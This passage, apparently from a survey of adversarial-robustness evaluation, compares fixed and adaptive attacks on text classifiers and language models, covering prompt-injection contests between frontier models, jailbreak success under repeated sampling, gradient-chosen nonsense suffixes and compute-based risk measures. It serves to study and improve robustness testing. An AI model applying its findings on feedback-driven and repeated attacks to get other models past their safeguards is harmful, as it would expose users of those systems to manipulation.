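|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in text messages | 1.0 | 25.3 | 51.5 |
| Spam, second dataset | 0.0 | 44.1 | 47.4 |
| Hate speech | 0.0 | 92.0 | 96.8 |
| Toxic comments | 0.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
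| False political statements | 1.2 | 63.1 | 65.5 |

PromptAttack often fooled GPT-3.5 in 2023. A tester who reused it on GPT-4o would have found almost no failures, although other rewrites fooled GPT-4o on about half of the texts or more. An attack method can go out of date just as a stored example can, even if it produces new texts for every model.

The high rates should be discounted somewhat because no human readers confirmed the labels. GPT-4o, the model under attack, also judged whether each rewrite stayed close enough to the original. This matters most for hate speech, because a message rewritten until GPT-4o stops calling it hateful may no longer be hateful.

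The results for Llama suggest that Dynamic Deceptor's success rate depends partly on which model checks that a rewrite is similar enough to the original. When Llama both generated the attacks and checked similarity, the attacks on Llama succeeded for 100% of the false political statements and 86% of the toxic comments. When GPT-4o did both, the rates fell to 61% and 53%. Sultana and colleagues had noticed that Llama approved rewrites of spam that kept only fragments of the message. GPT-4o's stricter check may explain only part of the fall, however, because the attacking model changed too.

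### One round or fifteen

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much a test misses when it stops after the first attempt. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios in which a language model does a job, such as reviewing code or drafting replies to support tickets, while an attacker controls part of the text it reads. A program checks whether the model's output breaks one of the scenario's rules. The attacker is another language model, which sees the results of its earlier attempts. The target model remembers nothing from earlier attempts.

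Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, with five contests per pairing in each scenario, 945 in all. A contest ended at the first success or after 15 rounds. Jain and colleagues also scored the same transcripts as if each contest had stopped earlier, so the scenarios, attackers and scoring rules stayed the same. The table gives the percentage of contests the attacker had won by each round.

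| Rounds counted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 13.0 | 9.0 |
| 15 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 16.8 | 11.4 |

(The abstract that Jain and colleagues published at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, gives slightly higher rates after 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%.)

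A first-round score is similar to a fixed-set score because the attacker writes its text without seeing any of the target's replies, but it writes a new text each time. Opus and GPT-5.4 lose no contests in the first round, and both lose some in later rounds. Opus has lost more contests than GPT-5.4 after ten rounds and fewer after 15, although the difference is too small to mean much.

The adaptive scores depend on which model attacks. Opus won 53 of its 315 contests as the attacker, and GPT-5.4 won 17. A tester using only GPT-5.4 as the attacker would have measured a much smaller gap between fixed and adaptive scores.

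Jain and colleagues also built a fixed test from the attacker's messages in 62 successful contests, which they sent unchanged to all three models, three times each. The messages worked in 125 of 186 trials (67%) against the model that the attacker had originally faced, and in 44 of 372 (12%) against the other two. The failures against the original model presumably occurred because a language model's replies vary from one run to the next.

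Attacks also transferred better in one direction than the other. Messages written against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but those written against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A fixed set built from attacks on Gemini would therefore be a poor test of GPT-5.4's robustness, even though both models are recent.

Other tests of misuse defences also find that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) reports two results for a defended GPT-4o-mini. In one, fixed attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time and adaptive attacks 8.0%; in the other, the rates were 3.5% and 8.6%. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, also found adaptive tests far more revealing than static ones, though the two types of test used different kinds of attack.

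### Feedback, attempts and allowed changes

An adaptive attack can succeed more often than a fixed test set because it uses the target's responses, makes more attempts, or is allowed to change the text more freely. Most comparisons vary at least two of these factors at once.

| Comparison | Feedback from the target | Number of attempts | Allowed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourati and colleagues: stored examples or direct attack | differs | differs | same |
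| Sultana and colleagues: PromptAttack or Dynamic Deceptor | differs | differs | differs |
| Jain and colleagues: one round or 15 | differs | differs | same |
| Jain and colleagues: 15 rounds with or without a record of earlier ones | differs | same | same |

The last comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of feedback. On three scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the target's replies won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers who could see neither also had 15 attempts, but they won 0 of 36. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference, but the sample is narrow, since Opus was the attacker in 11 of the 13 wins.

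The control also removed both the attacker's record of its own attempts and the target's replies. Without that record, an attacker may write nearly the same text 15 times and gain little from the extra attempts. Measuring the effect of the replies alone would require a third group of attackers who see their own earlier texts but not the replies.

Attackers won 3 of the 945 contests in the first round, or 0.32%. If each of 15 attempts had independently succeeded at that rate, repetition alone would have won them about 4.7% of contests (1 − 0.9968¹⁵), less than half of the actual 11.4%. But three successes are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and a true first-round rate of 0.8% would be enough to produce the 11.4%.

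Some evidence from text classifiers suggests that a well-directed search matters more than a long one. When Jin and colleagues chose words at random instead of ranking them by the target's responses, TextFooler lost most of its effect. In BODEGA, a genetic algorithm sent the models an average of 1,741 queries per partisan news article and changed 81% of their decisions, while BERT-ATTACK changed 90% with 910 queries. On single sentences of propaganda, the genetic algorithm changed more decisions than BERT-ATTACK, 84% against 72%, but needed almost 12 times as many queries.

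A broader search can also succeed partly by straying further from the original text. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) reports that a new genetic attack lowered accuracy more than BAE did. The new attack used nearly twice as many queries and produced texts slightly less similar to the originals, and either difference could have contributed to the larger drop.

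An attack can succeed without feedback from the target model if the limits on changing the text are loose enough. SCPN, a paraphrasing method in BODEGA, does not use the target's scores and sends only about 12 queries per text, yet it changed 82% of decisions on partisan news. Its BODEGA score there was 0.00 because the paraphrases barely resembled the original articles.

Less extreme attacks have the same problem. Przybyła and colleagues read 80 of the best-scoring examples that BERT-ATTACK had made against the BiLSTM and judged that 17.5% had changed the meaning too much to be valid. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, examined four word-substitution attacks on BERT and concluded that 96% to 99% of the altered texts did not keep the original meaning. Keeping the meaning is a stricter requirement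 than keeping the label, but the result casts doubt on the near-zero scores under TextFooler in Sourati and colleagues' experiment. Both of their settings allowed the same changes, but the direct attack could search for invalid rewrites that fooled each classifier, while the stored set contained only those that had fooled other models. People would have to read the successful texts from both settings to establish how much of the gap comes from real errors.

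## Whether adaptive results can be compared across models

The results of adaptive attacks are hard to compare across models because an attack produces new texts for each model. They also depend on the attacker's skill and budget. Many attacks don't work on closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and nobody can attack a model after its developer has withdrawn it.

### Success rates that measure different things

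Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates are unsound. A comparison is fair only if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and do so accurately. A medical trial would fail the first condition if it compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

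Their main example is a study of two jailbreak methods on the same model, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The study sampled 392 replies to each request for the first method and kept the most promising one, but sampled only one reply for the second. If a request succeeds only 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98% (1 − 0.99³⁹²), so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better.

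Repeating a request unchanged can work about as well as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study reached 88% on that model, though a different judge scored the responses. Some of the requests were harmless, such as one asking for tips on using dating apps, which inflates both figures.

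A judge can distort a comparison even if its overall accuracy is the same for both models. In a hypothetical case from the paper, two models each give a harmful reply half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. For the first model, it catches 76% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, so the measured success rate is 46%. For the second model, those figures are 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. Invalid rewrites can distort comparisons of text classifiers in the same way.

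### How two models swap places

The number of attempts can decide which model looks more robust. Suppose an attacker tries to fool two models on 100 texts (all numbers are invented). Model A has a serious weakness on 30 texts, where each attempt succeeds half the time, and no attempt ever works on the other 70. Model B has a slight weakness everywhere, so each attempt succeeds 5% of the time on every text. If the attempts are independent, the expected success rates are:

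| Attempts per text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 29% | 23% |
| 10 | 30% | 40% |
| 50 | 30% | 92% |

Model B looks more robust for up to six attempts and less robust from the seventh onwards. Both rankings are correct for their attempt budgets. A tester who publishes only one row of this table hides that the ranking depends on how many attempts the attacker makes.

Chouldechova and colleagues observed the same mechanism in Llama 2. When they made the model's replies more random, the success rate of a single try mostly stayed near 20%, but the rate over 49 tries rose. The extra randomness gave many previously safe requests a small chance of success.

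### Attack success and computation

One reply to the objection is to measure success at many budgets. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, did this for two families of open models. The Pythia models were all trained on the same text and come in ten sizes, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters in the classifier versions. They also used models from the newer Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

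They fine-tuned the models on up to six classification tasks: spotting spam, judging film reviews, choosing the more helpful or the more harmless of two conversations, checking whether two passwords match, and picking the longer of two words. They also tested whether the Qwen2.5 models refused harmful requests. Their main attack uses the model's gradients to choose ten nonsense tokens to add to the end of a text. They checked by hand, on samples, that the added tokens didn't change the correct answer, except on the password and word-length tasks, where the design guarantees it.

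Larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

The effect of the attacker's computation was much more regular. Howe and colleagues fitted straight lines of the form

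log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) = a · log₁₀(C) + b

where p is the success rate, C is the computation spent on each text, and a and b are constants for each model. The slope a shows how much the attacker gains from spending more. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a hundredfold increase in computation multiplies the odds of success by ten, which would raise a 10% success rate to 53%. Two models with different slopes have lines that cross somewhere, so their ranking must reverse at some budget if the lines continue, though perhaps not at one that any attacker could afford.

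The ranking can also depend on how attack effort is measured. Attacks on different sizes of Qwen2.5 needed similar numbers of steps, which makes the sizes about equally robust by that measure. But each step takes more computation on a larger model, so the larger models are more robust when effort is measured in computation.

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers on adversarial examples, adding 200 new ones generated against the current model in each round. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. For Pythia on spam, an attack that used a millionth of the model's pretraining computation succeeded half the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time after it. That training used only 0.001% as much computation as pretraining. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation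 in total because each round used more.

Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate on spam as the defender trains for longer. At every model size, the attacker could keep up with a doubling of the defender's compute by less than doubling its own, so attackers gain if both sides double. However, larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, and the researchers suggest that defence could eventually win if this trend continues, though this extrapolates from models with at most 6.7 billion parameters. The result also describes only how fast each side's compute must grow, not the total each side needs, which depends partly on how many texts are attacked because the attacker needs more compute for each one while the defender trains only once.

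### Counting the cost of an attack

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, use the attacker's computation as a standard measure for jailbreak tests. They limit the number of attempts per request and define risk as the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within that limit. They also calculate the average computation used per request until the attack succeeds or reaches the limit. The risk-compute curve plots risk against this average as the limit rises to ten attempts.

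Their main summary figure is the compute to 50% risk, which is the average computation per request at the lowest limit where the attack succeeds on at least half the requests. Suppose each attempt uses 10 units, and an attack on four requests succeeds on the first request at attempt one, the second at attempt two, the third at attempt four, and the fourth never. With a limit of one attempt, the risk is 25% and the average computation is 10 units. With a limit of two, the risk is 50%. The first request uses 10 units and the other three use 20 each, so the compute to 50% risk is 70/4 = 17.5 units. If the attack never reaches 50%, the figure is infinite.

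The unit of compute is the floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. Running a model on a text takes about two operations per parameter for each token. The total for an attempt includes the operations used to generate the target's reply, to have the judge read it, and to run any attacking model or gradient search.

Of the three attacks in the study, the one that used the least compute succeeded within ten attempts on 99% of requests to a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and on 94% of requests to the 7-billion version. Reaching 50% risk took 22.8 trillion operations on the larger model, 2.8 times the 8.2 trillion needed on the smaller one, a gap that the similar success rates don't show.

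Ehghaghi and colleagues also found a case in which two models' ranking reversed as the attack budget grew. They compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training, using an attack that keeps revising its request. The original model resisted better at low budgets, but the safety-trained version resisted better by the time the attack had reached 50% risk on the original. After ten attempts, the attack had succeeded on 98% of requests to the original and 75% of those to the safety-trained version.

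Under this accounting, an attack on a large model takes more computation partly because the model itself takes more to run, regardless of how well it resists each attempt. The totals are also hard to reconcile with the paper's formula. By that formula, a judge with 8 billion parameters that reads about 2,000 tokens should use 32 trillion operations, almost four times the 8.2 trillion reported for the whole attack on the small model. The published totals may leave out some of the judge's work or assume shorter texts, so they shouldn't be compared with another laboratory's figures. Ehghaghi and colleagues also did not test closed models or attacks designed around a particular defence.

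### Procedures fixed in advance

Researchers can also agree on the rules of an attack and run it again on each model. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021), an early example for text classifiers, ran TextFooler and two similar attacks under the same limits on every model. Each attack could try up to 50 substitutes per word and change up to 30% of the words in a news item or 10% in a film review. The altered text had to score at least 0.84 on an automatic measure of similarity to the original. Total queries were limited to 50 times the number of words in the text, or about 2,200 for an average news item.

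Li and colleagues report the number of queries an attack makes alongside the model's accuracy under attack. TextFooler reduced an ordinary BERT to 19.1% accuracy, using an average of 317 queries per text. A BERT trained on adversarial examples kept 38.6% accuracy, and the attack used an average of 405 queries per text. They admit that their query limit favours some attacks, since genetic algorithms and similar searches did poorly under it.

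*From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) standardizes more of the procedure. Its toolkit, RobTest, tests eight kinds of change separately: typos, lookalike characters, sound-alike spellings, synonyms, other words that fit the context, inflections, sentence structure and irrelevant additions. For each kind, it produces at least 100 versions of a text at each of several degrees of change, such as altering 5% or 10% of the characters. It can choose the changes by rule, without querying the model, or use the model's confidence scores to choose which words to change.

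RobTest reports both the average accuracy over all versions of the texts and the share of texts on which the model gets every version right, and the two can differ widely. When rules introduced typos into 5% of the characters, the smaller RoBERTa model classified 90.1% of the altered film reviews correctly on average, but it got every version right for only 35.5% of the reviews. When the model's confidence scores guided the attack, it got every version right for 66.3%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the guided attack found fewer weak points because it changed only the words rated as important.

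The final score for each kind of change gives half the weight to the smallest degree of change, a quarter to the next, and so on, because small changes are more likely to be valid. This helps with typos, where annotators judged 96% of the successful examples valid at the 5% level and only 6% at the 50% level. It helps much less with synonyms, where only 44% were valid even at the 5% level. Testers can adjust the weights through a constant. The paper recommends a smaller constant to emphasize large changes, but in its formula a smaller constant gives them less weight.

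The larger RoBERTa had better final scores on every kind of change. With the guided typo attack, the smaller model scored higher at the largest degrees of change, 5.8% to 4.0%. Nearly all examples at those degrees are invalid, so this reversal is not useful evidence about robustness.

For chatbots, Schwinn and colleagues propose simplifying the goal of the attack. A test could check whether a model can be made to use a slur, which a program can detect easily, instead of judging harm in general. Alternatively, researchers could train a model to reveal a secret key only when it receives a particular input. They would then know in advance that the attack can succeed, and nobody would have to judge the reply. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that such tests could stop reflecting real threats, and that a defence might do well on them and fail elsewhere.

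The same attack can give different results depending on the software used to run it. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) provides common versions of 12 attacks and 13 judges for language models. Correcting errors in how earlier software split text into tokens raised one attack's success rate by up to 28% on some models, with the same weights, data and attack algorithm. The toolkit also records queries, running time and computation, and separates the resources used to find a prompt from those used to sample replies.

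| Proposal | Attack procedure | Allowed changes | Budget | Left free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Three attacks on words and characters | Limits on substitutes, share of words and similarity | 50 queries per word of text | Whether labels still hold |
| RobTest | One method for each of eight kinds of change | Set degrees of change | At least 100 versions per text and degree | Weighting of degrees, use of confidence scores |
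| Ehghaghi and colleagues | Three existing jailbreak attacks | No general limit | Ten attempts, with computation counted | Adapting the attack to a defence |
| *AdversariaLLM* | Common versions of 12 attacks | Depend on the attack | Recorded, with no common limit | Choice of attack, judge and budget |
| Schwinn and colleagues | Well-documented attacks in shared software | No specific limit | No specific limit | Most details of the test |

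### Same rules, different texts

A standard procedure can use the same source texts and allow the same changes for every model. The rewritten texts will differ between models, but the quantity under test is still worst-case accuracy on the same source texts. This weakens the objection that each model faces different texts.

An attack gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and it may miss more errors in one model than in another. Suppose two models are each vulnerable on 80 of 100 texts. If the attack finds 72 of these weaknesses in the first model and 48 in the second, their accuracies under attack are 28% and 52%, although they are equally robust. An equal attack budget doesn't prevent this, because the same search may suit one model better than the other. A fixed set avoids the problem because it measures only accuracy on its stored examples.

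Using the same attack procedure on every model makes the attackers' effort comparable, but the robustness estimates only partly so. A ranking of models is more credible if it holds under several attacks and at every budget tested. If the ranking changes with budget, testers can report the budget at which it changes.

### How a procedure goes stale

Developers can train a model to withstand a known attack procedure, much as they can train it on a public test set. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia on spam messages with nonsense text at the end, then tested it with the text elsewhere. Larger models kept most of their protection when the attack inserted the text 90% of the way through the message, but no model reliably did when the text came at the beginning. They ran this last test only once per model because it took so much computation. A standard test that always added text at the end would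 have shown great progress and missed the remaining weakness.

A procedure can also be tuned to old models. Li and colleagues chose their limit of 50 substitutes by attacking BERT with increasingly long lists until its accuracy almost stopped falling. A newer model might have weak points that only a longer list would reveal. PromptAttack was similarly outdated by the time researchers tried it on GPT-4o.

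Testers can replace an outdated procedure with a stronger one, but the new scores are not comparable with the old ones. To compare newer models with older ones, testers have to run the new procedure on both.

### Closed and retired models

Researchers can rerun a test as long as the model's weights are available, though the results may vary slightly. *AdversariaLLM* reports that when standard software ran Llama 3.1 8B on several texts at once, only 19% of the replies matched those the model gave to each text separately. The toolkit's own method raised this to 71%. Some models' prompts also include the current date automatically, so the same test can give different results on different days.

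Closed models are harder to test because attackers can usually only query them or develop attacks on a surrogate model. Ehghaghi and colleagues simulated this by treating the open model Qwen3-8B as closed. Examples made against a smaller model succeeded on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B, but the researchers report no direct attack of the same kind on it, so it is unknown how much the limited access lowered the success rate. Comparing that 15% with the result of a direct attack on another open model would mistake the attackers' limited access for robustness in Qwen3-8B.

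A company can also change the system around a closed model. Schwinn and colleagues note that some commercial models resisted a published attack soon after it appeared, and outsiders can't tell whether the developers improved the models or added a filter.

Fixed test sets have an advantage once a company withdraws a model, because its old answers can still be compared with a new model's answers to the same questions, even though nobody can put new questions to it. Its old score under an adaptive attack remains comparable only while testers keep using the same procedure. If a stronger attack appears, they can't find out how the old model would have done. Schwinn and colleagues propose that companies give researchers access to fixed versions of their models for a guaranteed period, which would let testers run new attacks on those versions during that time.
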